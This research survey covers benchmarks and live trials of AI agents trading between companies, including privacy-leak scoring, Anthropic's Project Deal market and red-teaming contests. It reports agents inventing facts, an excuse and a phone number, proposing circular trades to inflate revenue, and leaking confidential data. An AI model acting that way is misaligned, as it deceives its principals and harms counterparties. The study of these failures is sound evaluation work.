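*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) describes a way to produce the records of many companies more cheaply. Its generator created 23 companies, and an automatic detector checked the data for signs that it was synthetic. Successive improvements reduced the share of records flagged from 55.2% to zero. Agents can only read this data, so they cannot change the evidence used to grade them. An ordering workflow must let agents change records, so its builders would need a separate ground-truth record that no agent can edit.

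Simulating separate departments within one company is an intermediate step towards simulating several companies. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tests agents with different roles and permissions inside one enterprise. The agents often managed their own department's actions but struggled to route work, pass on context and complete the last stage. Work between companies requires these skills too, but departments that get stuck can appeal to a shared boss, which separate companies don't have.

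### A worked example: one order, two leaks

In this invented example, a bicycle maker orders 600 sets of brakes from a supplier, which hires a carrier to deliver them. Each company has one agent and four private data fields. Only five of the 12 fields may cross a company boundary.

| Owner | Field | Value | May go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Delivery address | 18 Orrin Lane | Supplier, carrier |
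| Buyer | Latest delivery date | 23 March | Supplier, carrier |
| Buyer | Highest acceptable price | $48.37 a set | Nobody |
| Buyer | Sets left in stock | 1,137 | Nobody |
| Supplier | Sets ready to ship | 640 | Buyer, carrier |
| Supplier | Pickup address | 5 Calder Yard | Carrier |
| Supplier | Production cost | $31.19 a set | Nobody |
| Supplier | Another customer's name | Quillmere Cycles | Nobody |
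| Carrier | Pickup time | 14:20 on 21 March | Buyer, supplier |
| Carrier | Lowest acceptable fee | $412.65 | Nobody |
| Carrier | Other cargo on the lorry | Tansley pumps | Nobody |
| Carrier | Driver's licence number | KX-40718 | Nobody |

The buyer's agent asks for delivery by 23 March and explains that only 1,137 sets remain in stock. The supplier's agent agrees to a price of $44 and asks the carrier, in its handover note, to load the brakes after the order for Quillmere Cycles. The brakes arrive on 22 March, and all three companies' records show the same quantity, price and date.

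The seven forbidden values are deliberately unusual, and each starts in only one company's data store. Security researchers call such a value a canary. After the run, a program searches everything that passed between the companies. It finds "1,137" in the buyer's message and "Quillmere Cycles" in the handover note. The tool logs show when each agent looked up the value, and a search of later messages shows whether the recipient passed it on.

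An exact search would miss a paraphrase such as "we have barely two weeks of brakes left". El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore combine marked values with a search for structured fields and an LLM judge, while Hu and colleagues list aliases for each private fact. An agent can also disclose a fact without stating it, which leaves no statement to find. For example, if the buyer's agent raises its offer in steps and stops at $48.37, the supplier can guess that this is the buyer's limit.

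The run gets separate scores for the task and the policy:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Right goods, acceptable price, on time, matching records | Pass |
| Conveyance | 5 of 5 permitted fields reached the companies that needed them | 100% |
| Leakage | 2 of 7 forbidden fields crossed | 29% |
| Policy | No forbidden field may cross | Fail |
| Task and policy together | Both must pass | Fail |

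Scores should also be available for each principal. The buyer's agent leaked one of its two forbidden fields, the supplier's agent one of two, and the carrier's agent none of three, so the overall leak rate of 29% is not close to the rate for any one agent.

The leakage rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Each field has two possible outside recipients, which makes 24 combinations of field and recipient, 15 of them forbidden. Measured this way, the same behaviour gives a leakage rate of 2 in 15, or 13%. An advantage of counting combinations is that it would catch the supplier's pickup address going to the buyer instead of the carrier.

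Neither percentage measures harm. To estimate how much the first leak cost the buyer, researchers could start many runs from a state saved just before the message, remove the stock figure from the message in half of them, and compare the final prices. This would not capture the harm from the second leak, because the company harmed, Quillmere Cycles, has no agent in the simulation.

### Testbeds with rival or separate owners

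*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a combined score like the one in the example. It pairs two agents with different owners, separate memories and written privacy constraints, and gives them a joint task, such as producing a schedule. When GPT-5.1 played both agents, 76% of the 100 scenarios met every task requirement and 73% met every privacy requirement, but only 56% met both. That is close to the 55% expected if task failures and leaks were unrelated, so for this pair, knowing whether a scenario met one set of requirements would have helped little in predicting whether it met the other.

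Park and colleagues conclude that privacy constraints make collaboration worse. Under these constraints, partial task scores fell for all four models that started a conversation, but the share of fully completed tasks rose slightly for two of them, so the harm is less consistent than the conclusion suggests. Their analysis of failures is more useful to testbed builders. About 75% of the worst privacy scores came within an agent's first three turns. In a sample of failed tasks, 41% failed because an agent that could not disclose a fact invented one instead. A canary search would not detect an invented stock figure, so researchers also need to check what agents say against the ground-truth record.

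*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds tools and attacks. Each owner has a separate workspace with files, databases and policies, and a gateway records all messages between them. In the bargaining tasks, a buyer, a seller and an approver must complete a valid purchase. Each of the 124 tasks has one normal version and four in which someone tries to disrupt the work, corrupt evidence, extract private data or misuse authority. It scores task success and harm separately. Most of the owners are individuals, though, so the testbed is closer to a network of personal assistants than to a supply chain.

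Shekkizhar and colleagues come closest to meeting the conditions set out earlier. They recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using agents based on recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They scored each run in three layers: what happened in the environment, whether the final work was correct, and whether each agent served its own principal.

The third layer mattered in one scenario where a client and a vendor had to settle a dispute over a service failure. Both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential findings about the cause of the failure.

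Agents were also poor at checking one another. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one escrow dispute, a seller's agent told the platform's agent that a parcel's destination matched the order. The seller's record listed a different postcode, and the buyer had reported a wrong delivery. The platform's agent noticed that the tracking numbers conflicted but accepted the claim about the destination, and held the buyer's $428 instead of refunding it.

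Some agents never asked for what they needed. In one legal task, an agent reported that it had not received an expert's report but never asked the agent on its contact list that had it. Agents were much more likely to contact others when the task named the missing material. An instruction such as "ask the supplier for the certificate" therefore removes most of the test of whether an agent can find the right counterparty.

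The study shows that these failures occur, but not how often they would occur in business. AI tools did much of the labelling, with human checks on the labels that mattered most, and each model ran only in its own developer's or vendor's software. Most of the 488 scenarios are also cooperative. Only 58 are competitive negotiations or sales, and the largest group is 224 legal tasks in which agents share a goal.

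### Supply chains

Supply-chain research has focused on bargaining. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but their prompts contained the payoff formulas and the range of possible demand. They did not have to find this information in company records or keep files confidential.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a longer supply chain, in which two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade coffee for 90 days, each trying to maximise its own net income. Every firm's agent has its own container and sends commands to a shared server, which keeps the ground-truth ledger. Goods spoil, invoices fall due and deliveries can arrive late, so a poor decision by one firm affects others several days later.

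The researchers also gave both roasters a revenue target. In response, GPT-6 Astra proposed circular trades, in which the two rivals sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both record more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. A test of GPT-6 Astra alone could have shown that it would propose the scheme, but not that other models would agree to it.

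CoffeeBench's accounting removes most of the profit from circular trading. When the server values a firm's remaining stock, it ignores prices from trades between firms that also traded in the opposite direction. Circular trades can still help a firm reach a revenue target. The benchmark does not test whether agents keep their companies' data confidential.

Wang, Liu and colleagues focus on agreements instead of profits. Their testbed separates the facts of the simulated world, what each participant has observed, what each has disclosed, and what counts as evidence under the contract. Researchers can introduce a fault such as a late delivery, copy the state partway through and replay the run.

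Their clearest result concerns changes to an agreement. In difficult cases, 74% ended correctly when the ledger of existing obligations determined what a revision had to cover, compared with 32% when the agents' own proposal could leave obligations out. The researchers chose these cases to expose the problem, so the gap does not show how often it arises. In a separate comparison of 477 cases, their contract system did no better than a modular alternative with corresponding functions, so the rule about obligations may matter more than the particular software.

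The demonstration with three enterprises runs from the first agreement to the close of the contract, but it is a single run and gives no success rate. The experiments also leave out the time companies spend waiting for one another's decisions, which in a real road closure could last until after the goods have arrived.

### The missing end-to-end benchmark

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, June 2026) surveys research on agents and private data and finds no benchmark that tests an agent everywhere it handles data, including databases, documents, memory, tools and messages, under one explicit privacy policy. Separate tests can't fill this gap, because an agent may pass a test of database access and a test of email, then copy a permitted database result into its memory and email it to another company a week later.

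Later work covers more of the path. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) includes a benchmark that judges all the outgoing actions of one user's agent as it works with mail, calendar, notes and social tools over a changing sequence of tasks. *PiSAs* (2026) has 4 to 10 users in each of its 85 scenarios and measures leaks in outputs, messages and shared memory. None of the set-ups it tested protected privacy acceptably, and dividing the agents or their memory moved the leaks instead of removing them. However, the users in *PiSAs* share the same goals, and the agents make no tool calls.

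No public testbed appears to combine this full path with rival companies, large realistic databases and a separate policy score for each principal. The containers, marked values and ledgers needed to build one already exist. The most work would probably go into creating two or more companies with records detailed enough to be realistic and policies precise enough that people agree on what counts as a leak.

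Even then, the companies would be separate only inside the simulation, because one research team would run all the containers and choose all the models. Real trading partners can change models without notice, keep incomplete logs and refuse to share them. Researchers could reproduce some of this by having a different team build and run each company's agent, with only the hub's message format in common, and by withholding each team's logs from the others until the order has closed.

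## Trials with real people, goods and competitors

Researchers invent every participant in a simulated market. In Magentic Marketplace, a generator produces customers who each want a few menu items and one or two amenities. When Anthropic let agents trade its employees' real belongings, the requests were harder to foresee. One employee wanted an agent that haggled like an exasperated cowboy. Another told their agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. A third employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

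Surprises like these are the best argument for live trials. In a simulation, agents meet only the requests, mishaps and attacks that a designer wrote or a model generated. A language model could have made up the cowboy, but researchers would not know how often real people ask for such things. People also know more about what they want than any profile records. A simulation that checked only the category, price and payment would have scored the second snowboard as a success. Attackers with money at stake will also keep looking for weaknesses after a designer has run out of ideas.

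### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long trial in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each, asking what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers became their agents' instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adding what the person had earned and subtracting what they had spent.

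The agents traded on Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The system picked agents at random, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language. They also agreed to deals without checking with their principals first, which Anthropic does not recommend for real deployments.

Four versions of the market ran at the same time, with the same people and belongings. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, and others ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

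| Run | Model | Visible to participants | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus or Haiku, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus or Haiku, at random | No | No |
| D | Opus for everyone | No | No |

Participants did not know which run was real, or that the models differed, until they completed a survey about the results. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. People then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

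To find out how much the model mattered, the researchers compared the prices of the same item across runs. A total of 161 items sold at least twice. The regression has this form:

$$P_{ir} = \alpha_i + \gamma_r + \beta_S S_{ir} + \beta_B B_{ir} + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

Here $P_{ir}$ is the price of item $i$ in run $r$, $\alpha_i$ captures whatever makes that item cheap or expensive, $\gamma_r$ captures differences between runs, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is noise. $S_{ir}$ is 1 if the seller's agent ran Opus and 0 if it ran Haiku, and $B_{ir}$ does the same for the buyer. The two $\beta$ terms are the effects on price of having the stronger model on each side. The table gives these estimates along with some from separate regressions. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

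| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so each price effect was worth 12% to 13% of a typical sale. But the two effects nearly cancel, and the formula predicts that prices would rise by only 23 cents if everyone in an all-Haiku market switched to Opus. Most of the price advantage therefore came at the expense of the other party to the sale. Some of the extra deals may also have been ones that other people would otherwise have made, since the all-Opus market with 186 deals had no more than the other three markets, which averaged about 199.

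The estimates cover only items that sold, and agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

### What the parallel markets add

In a single live market, each item has one seller, one agent and at most one sale. If Haiku's users earned less in such a market, the reason might be that they had worse things to sell. Parallel markets let the researchers compare two sales of the same broken folding bike by the same person to the same buyer. The bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

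Simple averages would have overstated the effect of the buyer's model. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression estimate of $2.45, probably because the two groups bought different items.

The parallel design also let Anthropic test the effect of having a weaker agent without anyone losing money, because Haiku's deals existed only on Slack. The drawback is that the evidence about Haiku comes from simulated sales, although the belongings and preferences behind them were real. The extra runs reduce the role of luck in who bargained with whom, but they don't add people, since all four runs depend on the same 69 employees.

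Those employees did not appear to notice the difference between the models. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Some unfairness may not show up in these averages. If the ends of the scale stand for the seller and the buyer, a weak agent that sells for too little and pays too much would produce ratings on both sides of 4, which would cancel out.

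The rankings are easier to interpret. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey doesn't show whether people can tell that they have a worse agent. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

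The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues they would see again. One asked for an agent that would come across as "nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were co-workers. Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial, and nobody had a strong reason to cheat, so good behaviour there is weak evidence about how agents would treat strangers.

Even in this friendly setting, one agent made up an excuse. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, it blamed a delay on being busy moving into a new home. An AI model obviously can't move house, but a false claim about a bike's brakes would be harder to detect. Researchers have no ground-truth record of the goods in a live market unless they inspect them before trading starts.

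### Open-world evaluations

Project Deal took place within one office. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for also testing agents on long, messy tasks in the outside world. They define an open-world evaluation by five features, not all of which have to be present:

- The agent works with live users, services or platforms.
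- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- Researchers study one task or a few, closely enough to examine each run.
- People may help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested.
- The findings come mainly from reading the agent's logs, and less from an average score.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Developers can train models to do well on any task specified precisely enough to score automatically, so a high score may not carry over to real work. But a capable agent may get a low score because a website's check for human users blocked it. A few expensive attempts, with help when such obstacles arise, give a better idea of the most an agent can do and give institutions early warning of abilities that may soon be common.

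Their examples include an office shop that Claude ran with real customers and money, and a C compiler that a team of Claude agents built for about $20,000. The compiler project ran in a sandbox, but they include it because it was a single long task that people assessed in detail.

In a first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details.

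The agent succeeded, but according to the logs, it invented a phone number when Apple's form required one instead of asking for a real one. It had asked for help with the login details earlier in the same run, so it was hard to predict when it would ask. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, and they think this may have encouraged it to make up the number.

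The trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, it gave the checking to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400. Simulated workflows often leave out the time people take to reply, so they would not show the cost of waiting or how the agent responded to it.

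The task had only one principal, so researchers can learn little from it about agents with conflicting interests. But they could use the same method to study such agents, for example by having two small firms' agents arrange a real delivery and then reading both sets of logs.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may be unable to reproduce a run exactly, and that two groups attempting similar tasks may get results they cannot compare. Differences between runs of one agent can be larger than differences between agents, so these trials cannot rank models reliably. The internet also changes, and a later agent may find a published account of the test. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations because the standard conditions that make benchmarks comparable also make them less like real work.

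### Open competition and the Scaling Trust Arena

A market of friendly volunteers includes few attackers, and one research team can think of only so many attacks, so another option is to pay outsiders to attack the agents. In 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a contest with the UK AI Security Institute that offered $171,800 in prizes. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and about 62,000 succeeded. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a new version opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

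ARIA plans to apply the same idea to agents that do business with one another. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), argues that security tools are unlikely to work unless people have tested them against live opponents. A fixed list of attacks can go out of date, but competitors can study a defence and look for a way around it.

The Scaling Trust Arena has not launched. The plan in March 2026 was to open a public test version over the summer and launch in October, but as of 1 December, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page lists the opening date as early 2027. ARIA plans to house a miniature economy at a physical site in the UK. The agents there will manage whole organisations, which means they will do deals, pay one another, control machinery and offer real goods and services for sale. Some entrants will compete to make their organisations succeed, and red teams will earn rewards for exposing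 weaknesses. ARIA's partners include Andon Labs, which also worked on Claude's office shop.

ARIA has released an initial specification and is asking for comments, so the rules may change. The ARIA *Request for Proposal* (2026), which it published in March to find a builder, proposed the following:

- **Tasks:** in each challenge, several agents interact live. Each has a task and a set of security policies, such as keeping certain data private.
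- **Standard entrants:** they score for completing the task (utility) and for following their policies (security).
- **Red teams:** they score only for making another agent break its policies.
- **Baselines:** ARIA enters an agent and a red team of its own.
- **Prizes:** challenges share £250,000 each quarter, and each season has a grand prize of £1 million.
- **Openness:** anyone can eventually use the results and transcripts.

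Reporting utility and security separately prevents an agent from winning by doing nothing. The proposal does not guarantee entrants equal computing budgets, so a high score may partly reflect how much a team could spend. ARIA would record the cost of completing each task, which would help readers allow for differences in spending.

The March request was for a digital Arena, with physical elements added later, but in the current description agents operate machines in a physical space. The March scoring rules were written for separate sessions and may not suit organisations that keep trading. For example, a company might follow its policies all month and still go bankrupt, or make a large profit after one serious leak.

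Prizes also influence which attacks people try. Contestants want points rather than money and don't risk prison as a real thief would, so they may concentrate on whatever breaks a written policy most easily. Harms that no policy covers, such as two companies' agents agreeing to keep prices high, could go unscored. ARIA has told applicants that Scaling Trust is "not an AI safety programme", so safety researchers may need to propose challenges that include such harms.

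### Consent and harm to bystanders

Project Deal's participants agreed to let agents trade for them and to honour the deals, but they did not know that the trial also compared models, so they could not consent to that part. The secrecy was useful because people who knew they had the weaker model might have rated its deals lower for that reason alone. Anthropic limited the possible harm by carrying out only the all-Opus deals, and revealed the comparison after the survey. Researchers running a similar trial could tell volunteers beforehand that their agents may differ in ways that will remain secret until the end. Volunteers could then refuse, and those who stayed would still not know which agent they had.

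It is harder to get consent from people outside the trial. In AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The App Store trial took up Apple reviewers' time. Kapoor and colleagues ended their two practice runs before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue, and they warned Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them. This warning came after the review, so it was not consent, but reviewing one extra app was a small burden.

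The Arena could affect bystanders more seriously if its agents sell to the public. A red team that steals a shop's order list would have real customers' names and addresses. ARIA proposed banning uses that could lead to surveillance, forbidding agents from inferring anything from biometric data, and limiting what anyone can learn from human data. It also plans independent oversight. As a further precaution, the Arena could put invented customers in each shop's records and pay red teams only for obtaining those entries.

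Researchers can reduce the risk by requiring a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible, such as emailing a stranger. Approval makes a trial less representative of agents acting alone, but researchers can still see the agents' mistakes. If the snowboard's buyer had been able to reject the purchase, the log would still have recorded his agent's attempt. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend a second AI system that monitors the agent and flags problems as they happen. In their trial, nobody noticed the invented phone number until later.

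### Small samples and no exact rerun

A single success shows that something is possible, but not that it is likely. An agent that can publish an app in only 5% of attempts could still succeed on its first try. One success may be enough for an early warning, because Apple has reason to prepare for automated submissions even if most fail. A company deciding whether to rely on such an agent needs results from many more attempts.

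Small trials are weak evidence that a problem is rare. Suppose researchers inspected all the goods in 186 deals and found no fraud. If the deals were independent, the true fraud rate could still be as high as about 1.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a market with a million deals, that would be about 16,000 frauds. Deals among the same 69 colleagues are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

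Researchers cannot rerun a live trial exactly, because people have already exchanged their goods and learned from the experience. But they can publish the logs, as Kapoor and colleagues did, so others can check the analysis. With the participants' permission, Anthropic could also give the 69 sets of instructions to newer models and run the market again without exchanging goods. Participants could then say which of the new deals they would have wanted.

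In an open competition, the attackers change too. If agents break more policies in the Arena's second quarter than in its first, the agents may have become worse or the red teams may have improved. ARIA could help distinguish these explanations by keeping its own baseline agent and red team unchanged. If the baseline agent followed 80% of its policies in one quarter and 60% in the next, on the same challenges, stronger attacks would be the likely reason. The baseline red team could help show whether the agents had changed by trying the same attacks on each new group.

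## Who plays the other agents: realism against scale

Anthropic could fill its market with 69 willing employees, but most builders need substitutes for the people and companies that the agents they test would meet in deployment. These substitutes can be fixed rules, small models, people, or frontier models.

The most realistic choice depends on who the tested agent would deal with in deployment. If a shop will use an AI agent to negotiate, a frontier model in that role is the kind of counterparty the tested agent would meet, and a person would be less realistic. If the tested agent will serve human customers, a language model can only imitate them.

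| Stand-in | Main advantage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost free and the same in every run | Never does anything the builder didn't think of |
| Small model | Cheap enough for thousands of agents | Makes mistakes a larger model would avoid, and misses schemes it would try |
| Frontier model | Behaves as advanced agents do | Expensive, and often too cooperative when playing a person |
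| People | Bring real habits and preferences | Slow to recruit, and they remember the last run |

Fixed rules are also useful as a control. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households are language-model agents. Researchers often cite EconAgent for reproducing Okun's law, which links unemployment to economic output. Itkin found that the same pattern appeared when the households followed a policy with no realistic behaviour, because the simulation's accounting produced it. Researchers could run the same check on a simulated price war by replacing every firm with a script that picks prices at random. If most firms still went bankrupt, the market's rules would be a likelier cause than the models' judgment.

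### What a population costs

A simple formula gives the cost of the model calls in one run:

$$\text{cost} = N \times k \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $k$ the number of steps each agent takes (with one model call per step), $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ the tokens read and written in each call, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token.

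BazaarBench provides a realistic value for $k$. Wang and colleagues used 77,636 calls to run three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, or about 260 calls per agent. The token counts, 10,000 read and 1,000 written per call, are assumptions.

The prices are current list prices per million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 for input and $40 for output, which comes to 12 cents a call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50, or 15 cents a call. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page, for a small model, lists $0.10 and $0.50, or 0.15 cents a call. The last row of the table assumes that people take one minute per decision and earn $20 an hour.

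| Who plays the agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $39 | $3,900 |
| Fable 5.2 | $3,120 | $312,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3,900 | $390,000 |
| Fable 5.2 for 20 tested agents, Haiku 5.5 for the rest | $660 | $4,500 |
| People | $8,700 | $870,000 |

An experiment with three sets of instructions and ten repetitions of each needs 30 runs. With 10,000 Fable agents, those runs would cost about $9.4 million, nearly all of the $10 million the funders offered for the whole field. With the mixed population, they would cost about $135,000. The saving is large because background agents make most of the calls, 80% of them in BazaarBench's 45 continuations.

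Reusing text stored from an earlier call can reduce these figures, because Fable's price for that text falls to $0.20 per million tokens. If 8,000 of the 10,000 input tokens were stored text, a call would cost about 6 cents instead of 12, before any charge for storage. But agents with long memories could cost more, because Haiku's prices are five times higher for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.

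Scoring can cost more than running the agents. The LLM judge in BazaarBench cost about 1.8 cents per agent call, 12 times the price of a Haiku call in this estimate. At that rate, judging all 10,000 agents would cost about $47,000, compared with $3,900 for running them. Researchers could save money by using the judge only for the tested agents and checking the others against the ground-truth record.

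Having people play 100 agents would cost less than three times as much as using Fable. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since each person would have to make decisions for more than four hours in every run.

### Language models playing customers

The best evidence on simulated customers comes from τ-bench, which tests airline and retail service agents and normally uses a language model as the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the service agent throughout.

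The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, with success rates of up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and put up with mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and kept only 1% of them short, while people were polite in 15% and kept 29% short.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into a score out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, barely above the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

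Better instructions may not solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to copy the human habits they had observed, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because some habits became more realistic and others less so. The human baseline is also imperfect, because participants acted out requests written for them. A customer who has really lost a refund might be much less patient.

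A simulator can get the average success rate roughly right while getting the rates for particular groups of tasks wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with simulated customers. The levels ran from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

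Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably chance. The researchers chose those tasks because the agent had failed them in all five attempts, and it would have done better on some of them in another attempt even with the same simulated customer. Chance is a weaker explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, which ended well below the average.

The agent also served some groups of real customers better than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap was wider among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%). A marketplace whose simulated customers all write in the same style would not reveal that some customers get worse service.

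Changing only the model that simulates the user can change an agent's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested seven models as the user in 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. They also found that a model's price was a poor guide to how often it followed every instruction for its role. Google's open model Gemma-31B did so in 84.5% of conversations, at 1.75 cents each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77.8%, at 18.4 cents each, though it ran without extended reasoning.

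The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely affected the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A builder who checked only success rates would therefore miss the fault, and it could ruin a privacy test. If a simulated customer volunteers its address and date of birth, researchers can't tell whether the agent would have asked for more than it needed.

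Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking of agents changes. All three studies involve one customer and one service agent, so builders of simulated marketplaces would need their own version of this check.

### Small models in place of frontier models

The funders' call suggests replacing frontier agents with small models that imitate them. Itkin goes further and replaces each agent with a short formula. He collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from a language model, fits the formula to them and runs the simulated society on a laptop. The EconAgent version has 12 parameters, which determine whether a household works and how much it spends.

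Whether this works depends on what each agent sees. If every agent reacts to the same public statistic, such as the inflation rate, individual differences average out. With $N$ agents, the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so 100 times as many agents reduce it to a tenth.

If agents see different things, the error may stop shrinking. Suppose each shopper buys a product if it appears to cost less than $10. The true price is $9, but half the shoppers misread it as $7 and half as $11. The average shopper sees $9 and buys, so a model of the average shopper predicts that everyone buys. In fact only half do, however many shoppers there are. Itkin estimates the population size beyond which adding agents stops helping much:

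$$N^{*} = \frac{v_1}{m_1^2}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average change in behaviour that the misreadings cause, and $v_1$ is the variance of that change. Half the shoppers change from buying (1) to not buying (0), so $m_1 = -0.5$, $v_1 = 0.25$ and $N^{*} = 1$, which means a larger population does not help. In EconAgent, $N^{*}$ was about 29 for the decision to work and about 25,000 for spending.

Marketplaces and company workflows are difficult for this method because each agent reads its own messages and remembers its own deals. Itkin tested economic and social patterns but did not test safety failures.

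Another kind of substitute is trained on a complete simulation. *APS* (2026) describes a neural network trained on 8 million decisions from a run with a million language-model agents, then used to simulate 10 million agents. In each round, every simulated agent takes the action to which the network assigns the highest probability. This could be a serious flaw in a safety test. If agents of a certain kind would commit fraud 3% of the time, a network that always chose their most likely action would predict no fraud from them.

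No published study appears to have tested whether small models reproduce frontier agents' safety failures in a multi-agent testbed. Indirect evidence from BazaarBench is discouraging, because its adversarial instructions sharply raised GPT-5.4's rate of bad sales but barely changed GPT-5.4-mini's. The smaller model would have been a poor proxy for the larger one, although a model trained to imitate GPT-5.4 might do better.

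A direct test is affordable at small scale. Researchers could run a market of 100 frontier agents, save its state, and restart it several times with proxies replacing 20, 50 or 80 of the background agents. They could then compare how often the remaining frontier agents failed in each way. At the prices above, 30 runs would cost no more than about $94,000, excluding scoring. Passing this test would not show that the proxies work in a population of 10,000.

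Background agents can affect the results even when researchers score only the tested agents. When Wang and colleagues put buyers under deadline pressure, the share of their completed purchases involving a false listing or a double promise by the seller rose by about 10 percentage points in the markets based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. It did not rise in the market based on GPT-5.5. The markets also differed in goods and trading histories, so the background model may not be the only reason for the different results.

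### Many copies of one model

If 100 shopping agents run the same model, the same phrase in an honest seller's listing may lead them all to avoid that seller, without any contact between them. This would look like the effect of a rumour or an organised boycott.

Statisticians can express this overlap as an effective number of independent opinions:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' errors. If it is 0, 30 agents count as 30 opinions, and if it is 1, they count as one.

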